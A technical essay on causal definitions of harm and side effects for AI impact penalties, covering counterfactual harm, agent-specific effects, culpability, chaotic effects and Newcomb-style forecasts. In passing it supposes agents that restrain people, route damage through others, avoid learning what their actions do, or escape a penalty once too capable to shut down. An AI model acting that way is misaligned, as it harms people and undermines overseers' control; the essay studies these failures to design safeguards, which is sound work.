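A penalty could count only changes that leave someone worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of an action by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action. If action a led to outcome y in circumstances x, the harm compared with default action ā is

h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

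U is the person's utility, and y* ranges over the outcomes the default could have produced. The maximum ensures that only worse results count as harm. The formula for benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped.

They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under treatment 1, half of the unaffected 40% recover by themselves, so the total recovery rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as for treatment 2.

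To calculate the harm, we need to know who would have recovered without treatment. In this model, a treatment's effect on a patient doesn't depend on whether that patient would have recovered untreated. Treatment 1 kills no one. Half of the patients would have recovered untreated, and Treatment 2 kills a fifth of them, so its probability of harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

| | Recover | Saved by treatment | Killed by treatment but would have recovered |
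|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.1 |

Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Here the gain is 0.3 for both treatments. A penalty on the change in the recovery rate would therefore be the same for both, even though doctors prefer the first. To distinguish the treatments, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the agent's aversion to harm.

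Avoiding harm differs from avoiding risk. Suppose Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. An assistant that maximizes expected return multiplies by 20, which turns a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. One that is sufficiently averse to variance cancels the investment, because it treats market fluctuations as its own responsibility. It never adds the $10, although doing so could only help Alice. The agent in the sushi restaurant made a similar mistake when it took responsibility for the customer's meal. A harm-averse assistant, with Alice's unaltered investment as the default, never lowers her expected return.

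A more realistic test used a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data, with no drug as the default. The dose that most reduced symptoms was 19.3 mg a day, but with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A lower dose could remove 90% of the expected harm while reducing the drug's effect by only 2%.

Richens and colleagues also prove, under mild conditions, that any objective based only on actions, circumstances and actual outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions in some changed environment, even if the agent retrains there. The proof doesn't establish how likely such a change is.

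The basic definition from Richens and colleagues still fails when a second agent would cause the same outcome if the first did not. If the drone's default is not to bomb, the refugees die either way, so the definition gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues offer a path-dependent version for more complicated cases. Beckers and colleagues instead build actual causation into the definition. They say an event harms someone if it causes an outcome with utility below some default level and the person would have been better off with the contrasting outcome. If the default for the refugees is survival, the bombing harms them.

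This account replaces the default action with a default utility, which the designer must also choose. Beckers and colleagues consider a patient who dies because a scanning system overlooked a tumour that a human would probably have found. The family compares the death with what a human would have achieved. The hospital argues that the system is more accurate overall, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that system. Beckers and colleagues see such disagreements as a reason to state the default explicitly. Doing so makes the dispute clearer, but the designer still has to settle it.

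In another example from Richens and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, would have up to 10 seconds to respond to an alert. The car steers into a fence, which injures Bob less than the collision would have. If the default action is to stay on course, their measure assigns the steering a benefit and no harm. Bob says that he could have steered to safety if the car had alerted him. To assess his claim, we need an equation for how he would have responded, and we can't get that from the record of the crash.

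Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions, is too hard to compute outside simple models, and can't handle their drug example, where doses and outcomes vary continuously. Their definition is therefore easier to use in a penalty, but a designer would need the path-dependent version wherever several agents could cause the same damage.

### What outcomes reveal about harm

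Even a perfect trial wouldn't reveal which of the two treatments is harmful. It would show that half of untreated patients recover and that 80% recover under either treatment, but not whether the patients who died after treatment 2 would have lived without it, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) apply this limit to what an observer can learn about an AI's beliefs in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume the AI correctly predicts the results of each decision in its training environment, and that the observer can see those results. The AI may still hold any of several beliefs about what would have happened to the same patient under another decision. The observer can therefore only work out a range for the harm the AI believes it causes.

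The formula for this range in their theorem appears to contain a mistake. For the two treatments, it places the harm between 0.3 and 0.5, although only 20% of treated patients die. Their definition of harm leads instead to

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ harm ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

where p₀ is the recovery rate under the default and p₁ is the rate under the treatment. With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.8, the range is 0 to 0.2. At one extreme, the treatment kills only people who would have died anyway. At the other, it kills only people who would have recovered. The true values of 0 and 0.1 are both in the range, so the trial can't separate the treatments.

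The range narrows when outcomes are nearly certain. If every treated patient recovered, the harm would have to be zero. The AI's beliefs about fairness are harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues measure fairness by whether the AI thinks a person's outcome would have been different if they had belonged to another group. They prove that the AI's behaviour never rules out that it believes the difference is zero, because observing the results of its decisions doesn't reveal what it thinks would happen if someone's group changed.

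An impact penalty therefore needs more than correct arrows to measure harm. Both treatments have the same arrow to recovery and the same probabilities. They differ only in their equations, which a designer must get from knowledge of how the treatments work.

### Effects that pass through other agents

The tests become harder to apply when people respond to what an agent does. Suppose a robot moves a vase from a table to a shelf, and a worker then decides to knock it off the shelf, breaking it. If the worker wouldn't have touched the vase had it stayed on the table, the breakage is an effect of the robot's action. A penalty that counts such effects gives the robot a reason to stop people from reacting, for example by locking the worker out. Researchers on impact measures call this problem clinginess.

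A possible solution is to repeat the worker's actual movements in the comparison world while the robot does nothing. Damage from the worker's own choices then usually appears in both worlds and cancels out. But in this case, the worker in the comparison world swings at an empty shelf and the vase stays safe on the table, so the robot is still penalized for the breakage.

A stepwise comparison starts after the robot has moved the vase, so the worker hits the vase in both the actual and counterfactual worlds, and the robot isn't penalized. The penalty should also count only damage that actually happens. Otherwise, a robot that pushes a vase off a table and catches it could be penalized, because the vase would have broken if the robot had stopped after the push.

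Penalizing the robot for how people react to it encourages it to restrain them, but if the penalty ignores their reactions, the robot can avoid it by getting someone else to do the damage. The causal graph isn't enough to decide which reactions should count. Whether the robot threatens the worker into breaking the vase or merely leaves the vase on a shelf, the arrows run from the robot's action to the worker's choice and then to the vase. The designer still has to decide which kinds of influence on people are acceptable.

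It would at least help to know how much of an effect passes through other people. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) develops a measure of this. Its main example is an AI that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to a clinician who can override it. Suppose the AI recommends treatment C, the clinician accepts, and the patient dies, but the patient would have lived if the AI had recommended E. That could be because E works, or because E is useless and the clinician would have overridden it with D, which works.

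To tell these cases apart, Triantafyllou and colleagues combine actions from two worlds in a third:

1. In the first world, the AI recommends E, and we note how the clinician responds from then on.
2. The second world is what actually happened, and we note what the AI did.
3. In the third world, the AI acts as it actually did, while the clinician acts as in the first world. We compare the patient's outcome with the actual one.

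If E works and the clinician would have accepted it, the patient still receives C in the third world and dies, so the effect through the clinician is 0. If the clinician would have switched to D, the patient receives D and lives, so the effect through the clinician is 1.

An ordinary path-specific effect combines only two worlds, so it can give wrong results over several rounds. Suppose a clinician overrides the recommendations whenever the patient becomes critical. A bad recommendation could make the patient critical and so change the clinician's later actions. The most natural path-specific effect is always zero here, because it blocks the recommendation from changing the patient's condition. Without that block, the measure can wrongly show an effect through a clinician who never overrides anything.

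Like harm, agent-specific effects depend on more than the recorded probabilities. Triantafyllou and colleagues make them calculable by assuming that each variable's possible values have an order, and that increasing the variable's noise term never moves it down that order. They also prove that, for any choice of order and any probabilities their framework allows, some model satisfies this assumption and fits those probabilities, so we can't test the assumption using records. Time determines the direction of their causal arrows, since each state depends on the previous state and the actions taken in it.

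The method was tested in two simulations. In one, six agents moved through a small network and tried to spread out evenly by the end, each acting at random between 5% and 30% of the time. The test used 854 alternative actions, selected from 500 failures, that each had at least a 75% chance of producing success instead. The estimates stayed fairly accurate when the assumed rates of random action were wrong by up to 5 percentage points, but choosing the wrong order for the values could cause large errors.

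In the other simulation, the AI recommended one of eight sepsis treatments in each of up to 20 rounds, and a simulated clinician accepted or overrode it. From 100 failures at each level of trust in the AI, the researchers selected 9,197 alternative actions by the AI or the clinician, each with at least an 80% chance of changing failure to success. With trust set at 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's alternatives had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. Many better recommendations would therefore have helped largely because of how the clinician responded. This share depends on the simulated clinician's behaviour, so it isn't an estimate of how often the same would happen in a hospital.

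### Side effects and purposes

An effect isn't necessarily a side effect. In *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs* (2022), Ashton argues that an algorithm has side effects only relative to a purpose. He takes the idea from medicine, where a side effect is a reaction other than the one that the treatment is meant to produce. His procedure has three main steps:

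1. List the outcomes that the policy is meant to bring about.
2. Add any intermediate outcomes that are necessary for them.
3. Count everything else that causally depends on the policy as a side effect.

The second step prevents an agent, or its designer, from using the end to excuse the means. Ashton calls this step the omelette requirement, because anyone who intends to make an omelette also intends to break eggs.

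Which effects count as side effects therefore depends on the robot's purpose. If the robot lifts the vase to save it, the change in the log is a side effect. If it lifts the vase to make the log read "intact", saving the vase is a means, and the robot has no side effects among these variables. If it lifts the vase to clear the belt, the vase's survival and the change in the log are both side effects. The graph and the equations for the vase and the log are the same in all three cases.

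The word "necessary" is a problem when there are several ways to reach a goal. If the robot could also make the log read "intact" by tampering with the camera, saving the vase isn't strictly necessary, but it may still be how the robot chooses to reach its goal.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) offers a test that handles this better. As Carey presents it, an agent intends to influence a variable if another policy would have been at least as good had that influence been guaranteed. Suppose the robot earns 1 when the log reads "intact" and loses 0.1 for lifting. If the vase were guaranteed to survive, the robot would earn 1 by not lifting, instead of 0.9. It therefore intends to save the vase, whether or not it could have tampered with the camera. The test uses the agent's own beliefs about causes and effects,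 and Bellot and colleagues show that behaviour only partly reveals those beliefs.

Ashton warns that calling a harm a side effect can make it seem less blameworthy, because side effects are never intended. The law doesn't excuse all unintended harm. The Model Penal Code, which many US states have adopted at least in part, has four levels of culpability:

| Level | Ashton's description |
|---|---|
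| Purpose | The person aims to bring about the outcome |
| Knowledge | The person knows that the outcome is almost certain |
| Recklessness | The person could foresee the outcome and carries on anyway |
| Negligence | A reasonable person could have foreseen the outcome |

A side effect can fall under any level except purpose. Some legal definitions of intention are wider than purpose. Ashton (2021) quotes a clause from the Law Commission of England and Wales under which people also intend a result that they know would ordinarily follow if they achieved their purpose. If clearing the belt always breaks the vases and the person in charge knows it, that person would intend the breakage under this clause but would cause it knowingly, not purposely, under the Model Penal Code.

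An impact penalty usually ignores these distinctions and depends on the size of the change. Ashton's approach could help a designer decide which changes to penalize and how heavily, but only once the designer has drawn the arrows in the causal graph correctly.

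## Whether a time-free direction can fix what an agent affects

If a designer has drawn every causal arrow correctly, whether from timestamps, statistical patterns or physics, the robot's possible effects are the descendants of its action. In the warehouse, this gives a short and sensible list. It is less useful when effects reach very far or are chaotic, when someone forecasts the action, when the same events can be described in different variables, or when variables influence each other in a loop.

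### Effects that reach everywhere

A simple impact penalty would count the variables that an action affects. Yudkowsky objected that this count would be the same for every action. When a robot moves its arm, the arm's gravitational pull on everything else changes slightly. The change spreads at the speed of light and eventually reaches atoms on the far side of the galaxy. The action therefore affects everything in its future light cone, which is every place and time that a signal from the robot could reach. Even deciding to stay still moves electrons in the robot's processor. If every option affects everything within reach, the penalty can't influence which one the robot chooses.

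This failure might not show up in training. An agent with a crude model of the world may believe that its actions have few effects, so the penalty seems to work. If the agent later learns enough physics to realize that every action affects everything, the penalty stops restraining it, perhaps when it is too capable to shut down.

The problem comes from counting effects without measuring their size. Suppose the designer's model contains 100 vases and a million other variables, and any movement by the robot changes the probability of each by at least one in a billion. Compared with a robot that is switched off, a robot that waves its arm affects all 1,000,100 variables, and so does one that breaks every vase. If we add up the changes in probability instead, the total is about 0.001 for waving, 1.001 for breaking one vase and 100.001 for breaking all of them.

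Adding up the gaps only partly solves the problem, because a model with a trillion variables would add about 1,000 to the penalty for any movement. The robot would still prefer waving to breaking vases, but it would have a strong reason to do neither. The designer therefore needs a threshold below which a gap counts as zero, or a way to weight some variables more than others.

None of the accounts of causal direction supplies that threshold:

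- Time order rules out everything before the action. It doesn't rule out an event tomorrow on a star four light-years away, although the light cone does.
- Statistical methods leave out very weak links, but only because records are limited. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.001 in a probability near one half, a standard test needs about 4 million shifts with a lift and as many without. With more records, the list of effects would grow.
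- Garrabrant's histories ignore the strength of an influence altogether.
- In a given structural causal model, the designer has usually left out the weakest arrows, and so has already decided how large an effect must be to count.

The crew's load is only approximately unaffected by the robot's lift. If the crew loads the belt a minute after the robot moves, the movement has already shaken the floor a little, so the load is strictly a very slight effect of the lift. Knowing the causal direction removes the false penalty of 0.48 but not this tiny true effect. The work order came earlier, so it remains completely excluded.

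### Chaotic effects

In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow exponentially, on a timescale of about 14 days for the weather and about 5 seconds for a double pendulum. Park's *Causation Beyond Manipulation* cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry about two oxygen atoms colliding repeatedly in a closed container. By their 56th collision, the gravity of one electron at the edge of the observable universe would noticeably change where they collide.

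Park's main example is a butterfly that flaps its wings in Brazil a month before a tornado in Texas. He assumes that the weather is deterministic and holds everything except the butterfly exactly as it was. There are many precise ways to flap and many precise ways not to. Some lead to the tornado and others don't, but after a month the same proportion of each group does:

P(tornado | flap, k) ≈ P(tornado | no flap, k) ≈ P(tornado)

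where k is the exact state of the rest of the atmosphere. The flap therefore makes the tornado neither more nor less likely. But a tornado at a particular place and time is rare. If the butterfly hadn't flapped, this one almost certainly wouldn't have happened. The tornado depends on the flap counterfactually but not probabilistically.

Park contrasts this with a sneeze in London just before the tornado touches down in Texas. The sneeze also leaves the probability unchanged, but here the reason is that no change to the sneeze would have prevented the tornado.

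Impact measures differ in how they treat the butterfly effect. Suppose the robot's lift stirs the air, and a month later each of 1,000 districts has a 0.001 chance of a tornado whether or not the robot lifted. A penalty that compares the probabilities under do(A = 1) and do(A = 0) is zero for these tornadoes. A penalty that compares the actual outcome with what would have happened on the same occasion without the lift does count differences, because by then the weather in the two cases is effectively unrelated. A given district has a tornado in one case but not the other with probability 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.002, so the expected number of differences over 1,000 districts is about two. This adds as much to the robot's expected penalty as the vase and the log do, and waving its arm would add the same amount.

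Carey and Krakovna both propose comparisons of this second kind, which keep the noise fixed. They detect when the robot swaps the vases and prevent the sushi mistake, but they also count the weather as an effect of the robot's actions.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe the likely result in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. The agent does nothing if the penalty has a large weight, but a weight small enough to let it act may no longer prevent real damage, because the penalty can't distinguish damage from chaotic change. The problem gets worse as the agent predicts the details better. A coarser description of the world helps only partly, since it would still include changes in the weather. An agent could also try to reduce its penalty by keeping the weather near the baseline, a far larger intervention than lifting a vase.

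Comparing probabilities avoids all this, but one objection is that it confuses what we know with what is true. The comparison still counts the harm when an agent releases a poison and nobody can tell whom it will hurt. If the poison raises the risk of death by 0.001 for each of a million people, the increases add up to 1,000 expected deaths, even though we can't name any victim. By contrast, the robot's lift doesn't raise anyone's risk.

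The objection is stronger when the agent knows more than the designer. An exact movement and an exact state of the atmosphere together determine whether a tornado follows. An agent that could calculate this could choose the one way of lifting that sends a tornado to a particular town. If the penalty uses the designer's probabilities, the agent incurs no penalty for this choice. The penalty should therefore use the agent's information wherever it is better than the designer's. But that gives the agent a reason not to find out what its actions will do, and I can't see how a definition of causal direction would remove that incentive.

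The accounts of direction differ here too. Time order can't rule out the tornado as an effect of the flap, because the tornado comes later. Weather records would show no dependence between flaps and tornadoes, so a statistical method would draw no arrow between them. But if the factors are the exact starting conditions of the atmosphere, the tornado's history contains all of them, and the flap comes before the tornado in Garrabrant's sense. Albert's test counts the flap as a cause, because the tornado very probably wouldn't have happened without it. Kutach's measure is close to zero if we describe the flap only in broad terms.

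Park finds a similar split among philosophical theories and concludes that the word "cause" has no definite meaning in such cases. People normally use the word where counterfactual and probabilistic dependence occur together, but in chaotic systems one can occur without the other. That seems right, so the designer has to choose which kind of dependence to penalize.

### A forecast made before the act

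Suppose 60% of the robots in a warehouse run a program that always lifts the vase, and the rest run one that never does. At 8:30, a scheduler reads a robot's program, forecasts whether the robot will lift the vase at 9:01, and books a van if the forecast is a lift. The forecast is right 99% of the time.

The probability that the forecast was "lift" is 0.99 among robots that lift and 0.01 among those that don't, a gap of 0.98. If a technician forces the robot's arm up or down at 9:01, the gap disappears, because the probability is 0.598 either way. But if the technician instead chooses the program before 8:30, the gap is 0.98 again. The forecast is therefore an effect of the program but not of the act.

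MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, represent this by giving every variable an extra parent, its mechanism, which sets how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. Both the decision and an accurate forecast of it depend on this rule. Setting the rule therefore changes both, while setting the decision from outside cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision and does not change the forecast.

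They apply this to Newcomb's problem, in which someone can take a closed box alone or together with a clear one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if and only if it expected the person to leave the clear one. Causal decision theory evaluates do(decision), which doesn't change the contents of the closed box, so it recommends taking both boxes. Functional decision theory evaluates do(rule), which also changes the prediction, so it recommends taking only the closed box.

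None of this conflicts with time order as long as we specify when the intervention happens. The program existed before the forecast, so the forecast is a later effect of the program. Replacing the program at 8:45 would be too late to change the forecast.

The case is harder if the scheduler never reads this robot's program and instead runs a copy it obtained last year. Replacing the robot's program at 8:00 would then leave the forecast unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, would still say that the forecast depends on the robot's decision, because the same calculation produces both. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the universe performing the same calculation. Neither affects the other, but both results depend on what the calculation gives. In their theory, an agent imagines changing the result of the calculation wherever it occurs,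 not just its own action.

A calculation couldn't have had a different result, any more than 6288 + 1048 could fail to equal 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities, and call this the main drawback of their theory. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to use observation or experiment to learn the effects of "logical" interventions, which change a calculation's result. Physical interventions are easier to study because a designer can assign programs to robots at random, or choose actions at random in a way the forecaster can't foresee.

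Some time-free accounts put the act before the forecast of it. If the factors are the robot's program and the scheduler's error, the act's history contains only the program, while the forecast's history contains both. The act is then strictly before the forecast in Garrabrant's sense, even though the act happens half an hour after the forecast. Pearl's procedure gives a similar result if we record the act, the error and the forecast but not the program. The act and the error are independent, and both are linked to the forecast, so the procedure draws an arrow from each to the forecast.

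Garrabrant wants a result like this. In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), he suggests that the decision in Newcomb's problem comes before the filling of the boxes from an "agent-first" perspective and after it from a "physics-first" one. He hopes to reconcile them by letting an abstract model of the action come before the forecast and the physical action come after it. Putting the decision before the forecast may help an agent choose a decision rule, but it is the wrong order for penalizing an act, because at 9:01 the robot can no longer do anything about the van.

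But a penalty on acts alone can miss the effects of the program itself. Suppose a robot's program makes it break a vase whenever the dispatcher shortens its charging time. The dispatcher reads the program and so never shortens the charging time. The robot never breaks a vase, and none of its acts affects the dispatcher's decision, but its program does. A designer could detect this effect by also comparing warehouses where the robot runs this program with warehouses where it runs a harmless one.

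### Describing the same events differently

Suppose the belt carries two vases. V₁ and V₂ are 1 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken. The robot saves the first vase and doesn't touch the second, so it has one effect. If the designer instead records the total, T = V₁ + V₂, and the difference, D = V₁ − V₂, these contain the same information, but saving the first vase raises both by 1. The robot now has two effects, and its penalty doubles.

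The new variables can also create new links. If the vases survive independently, V₁ and V₂ have no link. But D is always 0 when T is 0 or 2, and never 0 when T is 1, so T and D are dependent, and a statistical method would link them. Time order can't direct this link, because T and D describe the same moment.

The warehouse penalty has a similar weakness. The penalty for lifting the vase is 2 because it counts both the vase and the log. With ten identical logs, it would be 11.

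In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner argues that side effects require a goal, which makes them "side", and an ontology, which divides the world into "effects". A measure based on the state of the world can therefore change when the agent adopts a new ontology. One reader replied that concepts such as "vase" don't lose their meaning when an ontology changes, because we can translate them. Another reader's example shows that translation can involve a choice. Land ownership once extended upwards indefinitely, and nobody needed to set a limit until aircraft arrived. People then revised the concept to suit their other goals.

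Causal reasoning does rule out some descriptions. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal model must specify how to measure and intervene on each variable. Someone can replace the first vase without touching the second, but can't raise the total by 1 while leaving the difference unchanged. This favours describing the vases by V₁ and V₂ rather than by their total and difference. It doesn't settle the earlier choice between H and the mixture K, because those variables are continuous and can take any combination of values.

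A designer could also mark which variables are related by definition. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Kalinin, 2026) describes a framework by Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock that treats unit conversions and changes of coordinates as constraints instead of causal links. If the model states that T is the sum of V₁ and V₂, the penalty needn't count T as a further effect.

Coarse and detailed versions of the same variable are harder to handle. As MIRI notes, the natural arrow runs from the detailed version to the coarse one, since the first determines the second. In Newcomb's problem, however, the coarse version has to come first. If we put it first, we could still add an identical copy after the detailed version, and we couldn't tell the two copies apart from the graph.

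Some deviation measures depend less on which variables we choose. Relative reachability compares whole states, so it gives the same penalty whether we describe them by V₁ and V₂ or by T and D. It still depends on how finely we divide the states, because splitting "broken" into many kinds of breakage gives breakage more weight in the average. Attainable utility depends on the auxiliary rewards instead. Turner says any reasonable ontology will do if it can represent what people care about, but the designer then has to make sure it can.

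### Loops and equilibrium

Water runs into a bath from a tap and out through a drain. Deeper water creates more pressure, more pressure increases the outflow, and more outflow makes the water shallower. The depth, pressure and outflow therefore influence each other in a loop.

Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, use this example to explain Herbert Simon's causal ordering. I is the inflow, K the size of the drain, O the outflow, P the pressure, D the depth and g the strength of gravity. The tap sets I and the plumber sets K. In convenient units, the other equations at equilibrium are

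O = I

O = K × P

P = g × D

Simon's method has three steps:

1. Find the smallest group of equations that contains exactly as many unknown variables as equations.
2. Solve that group, and draw arrows to its variables from any known variables in its equations.
3. Treat the solved variables as known, and repeat.

We know I and K from the start. The equation O = I then gives the outflow, O = K × P gives the pressure, and P = g × D gives the depth. Without using time, this method gives the order I → O → P → D, with another arrow from K to P.

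With I = 10, K = 2 and g = 1, the outflow is 10 and the pressure and depth are both 5. If a robot widens the drain to K = 4, the pressure and depth fall to 2.5, but the outflow is still 10. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, only the depth would change, and the water would be about six times as deep.

These are effects on the equilibrium only. Just after the robot widens the drain, the pressure is still 5, so the outflow jumps to 20, then falls back to 10 as the water level drops. A penalty that compares only the equilibria does not count this surge, even if the water floods the room below.

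Simon's ordering also depends on the whole system. No single equation determines it, as *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) states. According to *Robustness of Model Predictions under Extension* (2020), the method adds nothing new to structural causal models without loops, but it gives useful results for models with feedback. Simon's original search can be very slow for large systems, though Blom and colleagues prove that a much faster method gives the same ordering.

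The method requires us to specify which variables come from outside the system. Blom and colleagues give the example of a room's temperature and a thermometer reading, linked only by the equation "temperature = reading". If we treat the temperature as external, it causes the reading. If we treat the reading as external, it causes the temperature, which could be right if someone adjusts the heating to match a broken thermometer. Simon's ordering only passes causal direction on from the external variables to the others.

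Sometimes several equations have to be solved together, as when supply and demand jointly determine price and quantity. Simon's method puts the jointly determined variables in one group without ordering them. This is often enough for an impact penalty, because if the robot's action is outside the group and feeds into it, everything in the group is a possible effect.

Reading arrows from statistics at equilibrium is riskier. If the robot pours 3 extra units of water a minute into the bath, the level becomes steady when the outflow reaches 13, which requires a pressure and depth of 6.5, so all three variables change. A designer looking at the bath's graph might conclude that only the depth changes, because no arrow leaves the depth. The graph doesn't show the changes in outflow and pressure because pouring in water alters the equation O = I, which determines the outflow at equilibrium. *Causality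 and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (2021) therefore advises against reading such arrows as causal effects unless we can rule out feedback.

Kalinin argues that in physical systems where influences take time to travel, a loop at a single moment appears only because the model leaves out time. If we put time back, the current depth affects the pressure a moment later, which affects the outflow and then the later depth. The equations that remain at equilibrium have no direction of their own. To give one a direction, we must say which variable someone sets and which responds, as with Woodward's two samples of gas.

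Pearl objected that a relation without a direction only shows that the model lacks more basic equations. Kalinin accepts this and takes the more basic equations to be those that describe change over time. Feedback is therefore a case where time order helps most, as it did when the dispatcher read the camera log before writing the next order. But the records must be frequent enough to separate one step of the loop from the next.

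### Choices that direction doesn't make

Causal direction determines what stays the same when we replace the robot's action with another, but not which action to replace it with. On the winding road, careful driving has a large effect if the default is to do nothing and almost none if the default is to follow the road, although the causal arrows are the same in both cases. Lindner and colleagues note that doing nothing can be unsafe even from the start, if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

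Causal direction also can't distinguish good offsetting from bad. An agent that closes the front door behind it and one that puts the vase back on the conveyor belt are both reversing an effect of their own earlier actions. Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose, because opening the door was only a means to the agent's task, while saving the vase was the reason for the task. They conclude that designers need a new baseline that allows the agent to close the door but prevents it from putting the vase back.

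The table compares the answers for the five cases and lists the choices that remain.

| Case | Time order | Time-free accounts | Given structural causal model | What the designer must still choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-reaching effects | Rules out earlier events only | Statistics omit weak links; histories include them all | Includes the links the designer drew | Deviation measure: how large a change must be to count |
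| Chaotic effects | Can't rule out the tornado | Disagree | No gap in probability, but differences on individual occasions | Baseline: probabilities or the same occasion, and whose information to use |
| Earlier forecast | Effect of the program, not of the act | Can place the act before the forecast | Changes under do(program), not under do(act) | Default: another act or another program |
| Change of variables | Can't order two descriptions of one moment | Arrows can appear or change | Depends on the variables supplied | Deviation measure: which variables or states to compare, and their weights |
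| Feedback | Separates the steps if records are frequent enough | Simon's ordering works once we name the external variables; equilibrium statistics can mislead | Needs dated variables or separate equilibrium equations | Baseline: whether to compare equilibria or the path between them |
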